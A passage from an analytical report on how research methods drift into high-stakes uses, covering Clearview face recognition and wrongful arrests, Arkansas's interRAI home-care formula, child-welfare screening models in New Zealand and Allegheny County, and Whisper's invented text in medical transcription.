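Patents give a broader but less direct view of where computer-vision research goes. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, studied more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading meeting in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers.

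The researchers also closely examined a random set of 100 papers and patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, such as their faces, their bodies or the places where they live and work. Some papers made this hard to notice by calling people "objects". In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said this wording makes it easier to ignore what a method could do to people.

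The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference also grew over those decades, so the rise alone doesn't show that a larger share of its research led to surveillance. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, classified most of the documents by searching for a list of surveillance words. That method could count a patent that mentions security cameras only in passing, and miss one that uses the word "objects" for people.

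Patents are also poor evidence of use. A company can patent something it never builds, and patent lawyers often list every application they can think of to claim as much as possible. Applicants and patent examiners may cite a paper just to show what was already known. A police supplier can also keep its methods secret instead of patenting them. The study shows that inventors often draw on this research for technology that analyses people, but it can't show that any police force has used a particular method.

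Data "relating to humans" is also a broad category. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians, so its patent could fall within the 86% even if the car never identifies anyone. A better test of drift would start from a working police system, such as Clearview, and trace its code back to the papers behind it and their stated limits.

### Clearview's debt to published research

Clearview began in 2017 as SmartCheckr, a tool for tracking people across social media. Its co-founder Hoan Ton-That and his colleagues renamed the company a year later as they turned to face recognition. The journalist Kashmir Hill, who wrote a book about the company, says in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition* that its product "was not a technological breakthrough". Sidley writes in the opinion essay *AI* that the founders started with open-source tools and later greatly improved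 their search algorithm.

Sidley doesn't name the tools, so we can't tell whether their makers had asked people not to use them for policing. Clearview therefore shows that a small company could build a police product with help from public research, but not that it ignored any particular researcher's caveat. The new part of the product was its database, which by 2021 held more than three billion photographs taken from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites without asking the people in them. Facebook, LinkedIn, Google and Twitter all told the company to stop.

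An academic dataset helped Clearview present its product as accurate. MegaFace is a public test from the University of Washington in which a program must find the right person among a million other faces. Clearview tested its product on MegaFace in late 2018 and reported a score of 99.6%. It also ran photographs of 834 legislators from Congress, California and Texas against its own database, which then held 2.8 billion images. It reported a correct match for every legislator and equal accuracy for all demographic groups.

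Both results are encouraging, but the searches were easier than many that police run. The MegaFace database contained the person being searched for, and politicians have plenty of clear photographs online, while a suspect on a grainy security video may have none. Neither result shows how often the tool returns a convincing but wrong match when the right person isn't in the database, which is the most important thing to test.

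The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long run an independent programme that tests and compares face recognition algorithms. Clearview had not taken part as of June 2020. Ekeland attributed this to the cost and the need to translate Clearview's code into another programming language. The company entered in 2021, after thousands of officers had already tried the tool, and its algorithm performed well.

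### A free trial for any officer

Clearview avoided the usual purchasing process by offering trials directly to individual officers. Most trials gave an officer unlimited searches for 30 days. Clearview told officers to "run wild" and encouraged them to test the tool on friends and relatives. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that, according to data it had obtained, staff at 1,803 publicly funded agencies ran almost 340,000 searches from 2018 to February 2020.

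The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. Reporters contacted every agency on the list. Of these, 337 confirmed that their staff had used or tested the tool, 210 denied it and 1,159 didn't respond. Officials at 69 organisations first said that nobody had used Clearview, then found that somebody had. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up for such a tool on their own. He later discovered that a few had signed up in 2019 and used it to investigate threats against schools.

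Some of the 340,000 searches were only demonstrations or officers looking up colleagues, so the total greatly overstates the number of investigations. A few departments used the trial only to evaluate the product. In Leawood, Kansas, two staff members ran 50 searches and the department decided not to buy it. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer's trial lasted a year and included nearly 800 searches, though the officer knew of no resulting arrests.

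Local bans didn't always work, because a department can't easily enforce a rule against a tool it doesn't know its officers have. Police in Alameda, California, kept using Clearview after the city voted to ban face recognition in December 2019. The Los Angeles police found that more than 25 officers and investigators had used Clearview without authorisation, and banned commercial face recognition in November 2020.

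After March 2020, Clearview began requiring a superior to approve trials and an administrator to monitor searches. Training remained inconsistent. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cites a federal audit that found that agencies including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Secret Service used Clearview without requiring any training in face recognition.

### "An investigative lead only"

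Under Clearview's own code of conduct, search results are "indicative and not definitive," and officers must verify them through further investigation. They may not use the app as their only means of identifying somebody. Many police forces have a similar rule that a match is an investigative lead and can't justify an arrest.

Such a rule did not prevent Robert Williams's arrest, even though it was printed on the search result. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Clearview wasn't involved. The report sent to Detroit's detectives stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. It also described the match as "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for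 arrest.

The detectives put Williams's photograph in a six-picture line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

On paper, the detectives had more than the software's match, because they also had a witness. But a line-up is much weaker evidence when a face search has chosen the suspect, because the search finds lookalikes. As an invented example, suppose detectives think there is an even chance that their suspect is guilty, and a witness would pick the real thief 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent man who looks nothing like the thief 5% of the time, being picked should raise the chance of guilt to 94%. If the witness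 would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked should raise it to only 62%. The problem was worse for Williams because the contractor relied on the same video as the software.

The same reasoning applies to Ekeland's assurance that officers can easily check a match "with the naked eye". An officer can reject a bad match by looking, but when the software has searched billions of pictures for the most similar face, it may well return an innocent person who looks right.

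Ekeland wrote in June 2020 that Clearview knew of no false identification that had led to an arrest. In late 2022, Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent six days in jail over stolen credit cards. A sheriff's office in Louisiana had relied on an incorrect Clearview result to arrest him, though he had never been to the state, according to a letter that Senator Markey's office (2023) published. The Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, which sought the warrant, was one of the tool's heavier early users, with nearly 4,200 searches before February 2020 in the data that BuzzFeed News reviewed.

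The detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to a "credible source" and didn't mention face recognition. Clearview's code of conduct may make such omissions more likely, because it prohibits officers from using search results as evidence in court or in any court filing. The rule is supposed to keep unreliable evidence out of trials, but an officer who follows it literally will leave the search out of the warrant application. The judge then has no reason to ask what else connects the suspect to the crime.

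In January 2025 The Washington Post published a review of 23 police departments that had kept detailed records of their face searches. It found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. The Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a match.

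Eight is a minimum, because the count leaves out anyone who accepts a plea deal or never learns about the search. The data from the 15 departments don't give an error rate either, because some of the people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty, and departments that keep good records may differ from the rest.

### The police reply, and what Detroit agreed to

Police and vendors reply that the searches solve serious crimes. Ton-That told BuzzFeed News that Clearview had helped thousands of agencies with cases of child exploitation, fraud and murder, though he gave no specific examples when asked. US immigration authorities and the police in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, confirmed that they had used the tool in child exploitation cases. Ekeland cited Canadian media reports that Clearview had tripled the FBI's ability to identify child abusers and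 their victims online.

The benefit may be especially large when police are trying to identify an abused child. A wrong match still wastes time and intrudes on somebody's privacy, but it needn't put that person in jail. A search result that is much too weak to justify arresting a suspect can therefore be good enough for finding a victim.

They also attribute wrongful arrests to human error. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed Williams's arrest on sloppy detective work. He estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone, and argued that they should therefore be required to investigate further. He was right that the detectives should have done more, such as checking where Williams was on the day of the theft. Police also arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before they had face recognition.

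But the software still contributed to the mistake, because the detectives had no other reason to suspect Williams. A face search can bring up someone who lives far from the crime and has no connection to it, as it did with Reid. If many departments then skip the investigation that the rule requires, a vendor can expect its next customer to make the same mistake, and repeating the caveat is unlikely to prevent it.

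Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a line-up based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour.
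- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups addresses the step that went wrong in Williams's case. The older warning had left that step to the detectives' judgement. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, but only against Detroit's police.

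## How did research instruments come to set care hours and screen families?

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula from published research to decide how much home care disabled and elderly people would get. A nurse still visited each person and asked the questions, but a computer turned the answers into a fixed number of weekly hours. Unlike Detroit's detectives, who were always free to ignore a face match, the nurse could not change the result.

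The formula came from interRAI, an international network of researchers and clinicians that designs standard questionnaires for assessing people's health and care. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who became the network's president, had been developing such formulas since the 1980s. The home-care version sorts people into Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, whose members tend to receive similar amounts of care.

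### How the groups work

In *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care* (2000), Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman adapted the groups from an older system for nursing homes. They used assessments of 804 people who sought home care in Michigan in 1996 and 1997. Each assessment covered the person's health and abilities, and the hours of help they received in a week from paid staff, family and friends. The researchers priced those hours, counting an hour of unpaid care as half an hour of a home health aide's time, and tested how well the groups explained differences in cost.

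The formula first places a person in one of seven categories, which it checks from most to least costly. The Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017) lists them, from special rehabilitation to reduced physical functions, which takes everyone who fits nowhere else. The formula then adds up how much help the person needs with eating, using the toilet, moving around in bed and getting in and out of it. For people who need little help with these, it also considers whether they can prepare meals, manage their medicines and use a phone. It then assigns the person to one of 23 groups.

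Each group's weight is its average cost divided by the average cost for everybody. In the Michigan data, people with reduced physical functions had a weight of 1.41 if their physical score was 9 or 10, and 2.04 if it was 11 or more. If a state gave the average person 20 hours a week and followed these weights, someone who scored 10 would get about 28 hours, and someone who scored 11 would get about 41.

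The weights can also fall when a person gets sicker. A person with cerebral palsy and a physical score of 12 counts as "clinically complex", with a weight of 2.60. If that person catches pneumonia and has a fever, the formula moves them into the higher category of "special care", where the weight for the same physical score is only 1.37. Their hours would fall by almost half. These two groups contained 15 and 18 people, and Bjorkgren and colleagues warned that their sample was too small to give stable figures for every group.

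A larger problem for anyone setting hours is that the weights describe the care people received, which may differ from what they needed. People in the study who lived alone received about 35% less care in total, presumably because they had no one at home to help. The groups also accounted for only 33.7% of the variation in cost. That figure fell to 7% when the researchers left out the rehabilitation groups and counted only paid care, which is what Arkansas would use the groups to distribute.

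### What the authors said the groups were for

The makers never reserved the groups for research. Bjorkgren and colleagues named reimbursement as a use for them, and interRAI's *Resource Allocation* page lists it alongside staffing and comparisons between programmes. Bjorkgren and colleagues did include caveats in the 2000 paper, calling the study a first attempt, noting that all the clients came from one state's programme, and asking for more analysis of how paid and unpaid care replace each other.

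Using a client's group to pay an agency is safer than using it to fix that client's hours. An agency that receives the average amount for each of 100 clients can spend less on some and more on others, so the formula's errors partly cancel out, which can't happen for one person whose hours are fixed. Even among the Michigan clients with reduced physical functions who needed the most physical help, the standard deviation of the cost of care was 74% of the average.

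Fries did not object to dividing care this way. According to The Guardian's *What happened when a 'wildly irrational' algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021), he acknowledged that the system wasn't designed to calculate how many hours people need. He said it divides whatever money a state provides as fairly as possible, and added, "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct."

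He did disagree with how Arkansas made the change. In an earlier interview, he said he advises governments to let existing clients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some room to alter the results. He said Arkansas officials didn't listen and called what they did "really stupid". His advice was good, but he described it publicly only after the cuts, so we don't know exactly what he told the state beforehand.

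Arkansas is therefore only a partial case of drift. The state bought a method whose authors had recommended it for payment, ignored the warnings about the small Michigan sample, and turned a description of average care into a limit on each person's care.

### From a questionnaire to a fixed number of hours

According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department began using the long questionnaire in 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. Nurses still set the hours. In January 2016 the department merged two home-care programmes into ARChoices and began using the groups to set the hours as well. Federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

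The department had a reasonable argument for the change, because two nurses might give very different hours to people with the same disability. It said the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Critics replied that the department had shown no evidence of such bias.

The department, not interRAI, decided how many hours each group would get. It later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers, according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state. Under the old rules, some people could receive up to 56 hours a week. The new maximum was 81 hours, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it, and that November only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours.

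In May 2016 the department found that it had cut the hours of 47% of the people in the programme, or about 4,000. It also raised some people's hours, but published no figures on the size of the cuts or increases. The seven people who later sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%. They were severely disabled and probably lost more than most. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and can't use her hands, went from eight hours of help a day to about four.

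For many activities, the nurse scored the client from 0, for someone fully independent, to 6, for someone totally dependent. A 3 meant "limited assistance" and a 4 meant "extensive assistance". The lawyers found that for some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items removed dozens of hours of care a month. Two careful nurses could easily disagree about which number was right. The nurse's judgement still affected the hours, but now through the questionnaire, where neither the nurse nor the client could see its effect.

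### An error that came to light in court

Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman who had lost care hours, sued the department in federal court. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, asked Fries to work out her group himself from her answers. His result didn't match the state's. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

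The company that ran the software had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was close. The company accepted blame for a separate mistake in how it had coded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few.

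As with the Dutch probation service's OxRec, the software did not match the published formula, and the agency hadn't noticed. Arkansas had even less chance of catching the mistake. The official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

### Courts rule on notice, and the cuts return

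Jacobs won only part of her case. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the department had not properly notified her of the reasons for the cut, but he rejected her claim that the programme lacked clear enough standards. The department could therefore keep the formula if it explained cuts better in its letters, and it did both.

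The seven people who sued in state court in January 2017 argued that the department had adopted the formula without properly telling the public. A judge temporarily protected their hours. The state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Guardian quotes the court as finding that people had "gone without bathing", missed treatments and faced a greater risk of falls. In May 2018 the lower court barred the formula for everyone in the state until the department adopted it properly.

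These rulings protected people, but no court decided whether the groups were a sound way to set one person's hours. Arkansas lost because of how it had announced its method, whereas Robodebt's averaging was itself unlawful.

The state replaced the groups on 1 January 2019. Under the new system, nurses from the company Optum ask the questions and another algorithm decides who is eligible. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*, the state planned to calculate hours from the minutes of help a person needs with tasks such as dressing and bathing, and to cap spending per person. The change was part of an effort to cut $835 million from the growth in spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

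More people lost care under the new system, which found 30% of those in the programme ineligible, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought the cuts. Ginger Elder, one of those found ineligible, had been receiving about 30 hours of care a week. She alleged in *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021) that the department ended her care in March 2019 although she had appealed in time, leaving her without it for two months. The department later restored about 30 hours. In 2023 it agreed to pay $460,000 to settle the case and to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

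The second round of cuts came from a different algorithm, so interRAI's groups can't have been the only problem. A state can use almost any scoring system to spend less. But the groups made the first round harder to challenge, because nobody in the department could explain why a particular person had lost hours.

Other states have since adopted interRAI assessments for people with developmental disabilities. In Nebraska, nearly 900 people had their funding cut, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). The new assessment placed two brothers in their forties two levels lower than the old one had, although a psychologist had recently found that they needed continuous one-to-one care, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. The state later moved one brother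 up a level because he breathes through a tube in his neck.

De Liban now leads TechTonic Justice, one of four non-profits that backed a lawsuit against Nebraska in May 2026. In August the state hired a consultancy to spend four months reviewing how it had introduced the assessment, as announced in Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation* (2026). Indiana began using interRAI in January 2026 to decide who qualifies for some home care, and by October it was reviewing those assessments too, according to Klemann's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026).

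### New Zealand's model and the study its minister refused

In child-welfare prediction, by contrast, the researchers wanted from the beginning for a government to use their model. In 2012 a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built a model for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. It used benefit and child-protection records to estimate the chance that officials would find a child had been maltreated by age five. It covered families who had received public benefits before the child turned two. Its AUC was 0.76, the same as OxRec's in Sweden.

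Among the tenth of children with the highest scores, 48% later had such a finding, as did 37% of those in the top fifth. The blog Reimagining Social Work cites these figures and compares the first to boarding a plane with a 48% chance of arriving. The two figures imply a rate of only 26% in the second-highest tenth. The plane comparison is unfair if a high score leads only to an offer of help that a family can decline, but much fairer if it leads to an investigation.

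The ministry asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, to review the ethics of the model. He took the risks of stigma and lost privacy seriously, but concluded that the government could reduce them or that the possible benefits could outweigh them. Officials then proposed a study that would score newborns and wait to see which came to harm, without acting on the scores.

In 2015 the minister, Anne Tolley, refused. "Not on my watch," she wrote on the proposal, adding that these were "children not lab rats".

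The officials had a good scientific reason for the design, since successful help would have made the model's predictions look wrong. The families would still have received the ordinary services. Tolley's objection is also strong, because the state would have identified particular babies as in danger and then deliberately done nothing with the information. Researchers can avoid part of this conflict by testing a model on old records, where they can no longer help or harm anyone, though this doesn't show how well the model works with new data.

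### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Vaithianathan's next model went into use without such a study. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hired her and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a social-work researcher, to help staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. These call screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, began operating in August 2016.

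When a call comes in, the software searches the county's records for the people involved, including records of earlier child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health services. It estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also estimated the chance of another call about the child if the county didn't investigate. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20.

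The developers and the county limited the score to this one decision. Investigators were not supposed to see it, and it was not supposed to influence whether they believed the allegation or whether a judge removed a child. Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a social-work scholar, reviewed the tool's ethics and approved its use partly because a high score would lead to an investigation and not directly to a removal.

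The score was advisory for most calls, but for the highest scores the software displayed a "mandatory" instruction to investigate, which a screener could override only with a supervisor's approval. In an investigation, an official questions the family and inspects the home, though this is less serious than losing a child.

Predicting removals also has a built-in weakness, because the county itself decides which children to remove. If it has been too quick to remove children from poor or Black families, a model trained on those removals will give similar families high scores. The developers partly addressed this by comparing scores with hospital records. Children with high scores were also treated for injuries more often, which suggests that the score reflects real danger to some extent.

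### The evidence on both sides

The county commissioned an independent evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. In 2019 they reported that screeners using the tool had become better at choosing children who turned out to need further help, but slightly less accurate for children whose cases the screeners closed without investigating. Racial differences in the cases the county opened had narrowed somewhat. Greater consistency between screeners is one of the main benefits people expect from such a score, but the evaluation found no improvement in it.

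For a time, a technical fault made the software calculate some inputs incorrectly, so some of the scores shown to screeners were too high or too low. This let other researchers see whether screeners would follow a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated what those scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Decisions had moved towards the scores after the tool arrived, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if that meant asking a supervisor for an override.

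This is unusually good evidence against complete automation bias. The screeners could hear the caller and look at much of the same history, which gave them independent grounds for doubt. An Arkansas nurse might have had the same doubts but could not act on them.

In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on research from Carnegie Mellon University that found a racial gap in the scores. Acting alone, the tool would have sent a share of Black children for investigation that was 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The gap was 9 points when screeners made the decisions, and they disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. The county replied that a tool acting alone was hypothetical and far removed from how its staff worked.

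The reply describes the process correctly, but it depends on screeners continuing to disagree with the tool, which the mandatory instruction made harder in the cases with the highest scores. The research also does not support the idea that the tool made the county's decisions fairer by correcting biased staff, since here the staff were correcting the tool.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published an analysis of the tool's design in 2023. They criticised the use of records from jails, juvenile probation and mental-health services, because families who depend on public services have more of these records and may be unable to escape their history. They also examined the practice of giving a household the score of its highest-scoring child. If, hypothetically, each child had an independent 5% chance of a top score, a one-child household would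 get one 5% of the time and a four-child household about 19% of the time. Siblings share much of their history, so the real difference would be smaller.

The developers' main defence is that the county has to screen calls somehow, and that its staff previously did so using the same records, with little time and no consistent way to weigh the information. They also revised the model and published how they built it. This defence justifies comparing the tool with ordinary screening, as the Stanford evaluation did. It doesn't address the ACLU's objections to particular design choices, because the county could keep using a score and still drop the jail records or score each child separately.

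Oregon had built a similar tool, inspired by Allegheny's. Weeks after the Associated Press report, the state decided to stop using it at the end of June 2022. Officials told staff that a new process would reduce racial disparities, and a spokesman said the algorithm was no longer necessary because it didn't fit that process. The state replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that screeners answer themselves. Oregon didn't publish a finding that its tool was inaccurate or biased, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about the quality of either tool.

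By January 2023, the US Justice Department had begun examining complaints that Allegheny County's tool might discriminate against parents with disabilities, the Associated Press reported. The county was still using the tool in 2025.

### What changed when the researchers stayed

In Arkansas, interRAI licensed its formula to a software company, and the state decided how many hours of care each group would get. About ten months after the cuts began, an opposing lawyer asked Fries to check one woman's group, and he discovered that the software gave a different answer from his own. Allegheny's developers worked for the county throughout and could correct the model and replace it with new versions. The tool kept the purpose they had designed it for.

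The researchers' presence didn't prevent errors, since the faulty scores still reached the screeners. It also gave them an interest in the tool's success, and Dare had reviewed both their New Zealand model and the American one. The county reduced this problem by letting researchers outside the team study its data, even when the results were embarrassing. In Arkansas, by contrast, beneficiaries had to sue to learn that there was a formula.

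Long involvement also makes it easier to build the next model. Allegheny later worked with the same developers on a programme that scores families with newborn babies, which is close to what Tolley had refused to allow even as a study. This time the score is used to offer support, and parents can opt out. Veale's (2019) *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* has a chapter on "function creep", the gradual spread of a system to new uses, inside the county and beyond it. Allegheny also screens abuse calls by computer, and if call screeners could see a family's score years later, a high score meant to prompt an offer of help could also lead to an investigation.

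## Do speech and language models follow the same course?

Allegheny County's developers could correct their model because they knew who was using it and for which decision. OpenAI gave up that knowledge in September 2022, when it released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, for anyone to download. People can use it to caption a film, take the minutes of a meeting or write up a visit to the doctor without telling OpenAI.

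### A list of exclusions in place of an intended use

OxRec's developers could name a population, an outcome and a follow-up period, so an agency could check its planned use against them. Developers of a general model mostly list the uses they advise against, because they have no single use to describe.

Hugging Face's *Whisper*, a page on a popular model-sharing site, reproduces parts of OpenAI's original model card. OpenAI intends the model primarily for AI researchers, though it also describes Whisper as potentially "quite useful" to developers. It cautions against transcribing people without their consent and against using the model to classify them. It also recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccurate text could lead to bad outcomes, and strongly recommends that anyone who deploys Whisper first test it in their own setting.

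Like the OxRec paper, the card contains both an exclusion and a condition that an adopter can meet. But the exclusion is vague and doesn't mention medicine. A hospital could argue that the doctor makes the decisions and the transcript only records them, although the next doctor may choose a treatment based on that record. OpenAI conceded in the same card that it couldn't restrict a released model to "intended" uses, or draw a reasonable line between research and other uses.

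The licence also allows more than the card recommends. OpenAI released Whisper under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, so a company can build it into a medical product without breaching the licence. An employee can start using it without a contract or a budget. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press investigation, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that people had downloaded one recent version from Hugging Face more than 4.2 million times in a month.

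At least one distributor has passed on a weaker warning. Microsoft offers Whisper through its cloud service, and its catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, advises customers only to use the model "with caution in high-risk domains". For a newer version, large-v3, Microsoft provides a summary generated with ChatGPT and refers readers to the original model card.

### Sentences nobody spoke

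Whisper's encoder converts sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses these to produce text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. When the recording contains a long pause or only background noise, the decoder has little sound to work from but can still predict which words usually come next. It can then produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, an error researchers call a hallucination. In the model card, OpenAI offered a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

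The usual measure of accuracy, the word error rate, hides this problem. It is the number of words a program substitutes, inserts or deletes, divided by the number of words spoken. If a patient speaks 1,000 words, a transcript with ten misspelt words has an error rate of 1%, and so does an otherwise perfect transcript with an invented ten-word sentence about a drug the patient never took. A reader can usually work out the misspelt words, but may have no reason to doubt the invented sentence.

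*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. The study used 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from recorded interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

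They confirmed invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably in part because people with aphasia pause for longer. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. Some described violence, while others included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. In one clip, a speaker retelling Cinderella said that Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" In another, it added an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

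The method misses any invented text that came out the same both times, so 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings. The 38% figure is less certain because it depends on what the researchers counted as harmful, and interviews about fairy tales and picture stories differ from medical consultations.

A rate of about 1% per clip adds up over a longer recording. If each ten-second clip had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, a 15-minute consultation would have a 60% chance of containing some, and an hour-long meeting a 97% chance. This may help explain why developers who spoke to the Associated Press gave much higher figures. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.

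### Whisper in the consulting room

Burke and Schellmann found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. The users included Children's Hospital Los Angeles and the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language so that it could transcribe and summarise consultations, and estimated that clinicians had used the tool for seven million visits.

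Nabla replied that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It said that no model is perfect and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note, though that requirement might change. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company kept studying how to reduce invented text and used researchers' feedback in its updates.

Approval by a clinician is a real safeguard, since a doctor who has just seen the patient will notice that nobody mentioned a "terror knife". *Calm-Whisper* (2025), a paper on fixing the problem, also says that reviewers can recognise most inventions in speech transcripts. But Nabla's tool deleted the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons", so a clinician who wasn't sure whether a patient had mentioned a symptom had only their own memory to check. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters that "you can't catch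 errors if you take away the ground truth". Deleting the audio protects patients if someone breaks into the company's systems, but Nabla could have provided much of that protection by deleting recordings once the clinician had approved the note.

The caveat came before Whisper was used in medicine. The Decoder's *Whisper*, covering the 2022 release, reported that OpenAI was publishing the model primarily for research and had warned that it might transcribe words nobody had spoken. The advice against high-risk uses was also public by October 2024, when hospitals were still adopting the tool. Nabla confirmed that it used Whisper, which clearly links the model to clinics, and medical notes affect people's care. Whisper's use in medicine therefore counts as drift under this report's test.

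The case is less severe than it first appears because OpenAI had invited developers to build on Whisper if they tested it first, and Nabla may have done so, although its published replies to the reporters gave no error rate. Burke and Schellmann also didn't identify a patient harmed by an invented sentence, but such a case would be hard to find because consultations are confidential. Schellmann co-wrote both their investigation and the academic study, so the two aren't fully independent.

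### Retests and newer models

Whisper improved soon after the first tests. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 problem clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Those clips had failed in 312 of 374 runs in the spring, so chance can't explain the drop. The researchers attributed the improvement to updates from late November. If the rate per clip fell to 0.1%, the hypothetical 15-minute consultation would still have about a 9% chance of containing a hallucination.

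In a later paper, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found invented text in at least 0.9% of recordings, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases involved speakers with aphasia. The study is mostly not a new test, because the team collected the transcripts in October 2023, before the updates.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly use recordings without speech, so the correct transcript is blank and any text is an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites such a test of Whisper large-v3 by Barański and colleagues. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues tested the same version on a different set of sounds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports a similar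 test of newer systems from other developers.

| Test | System | Recordings | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, spring 2023 | Short clips of speech | 1.4% |
| Mei and colleagues | Whisper, October 2023 | Longer clips of speech | At least 0.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | No speech | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | No speech | 86.9% |
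| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR | Noise only | 25.2% each |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | Noise only | 29.3% |

The high figures show that silence and noise remained a weakness in a version newer than the one Koenecke and colleagues first tested. They don't mean that Whisper got worse, because a consultation consists mostly of speech. None of these tests used medical consultations, so they don't measure the error rate of Nabla's product or of its competitors in 2026.

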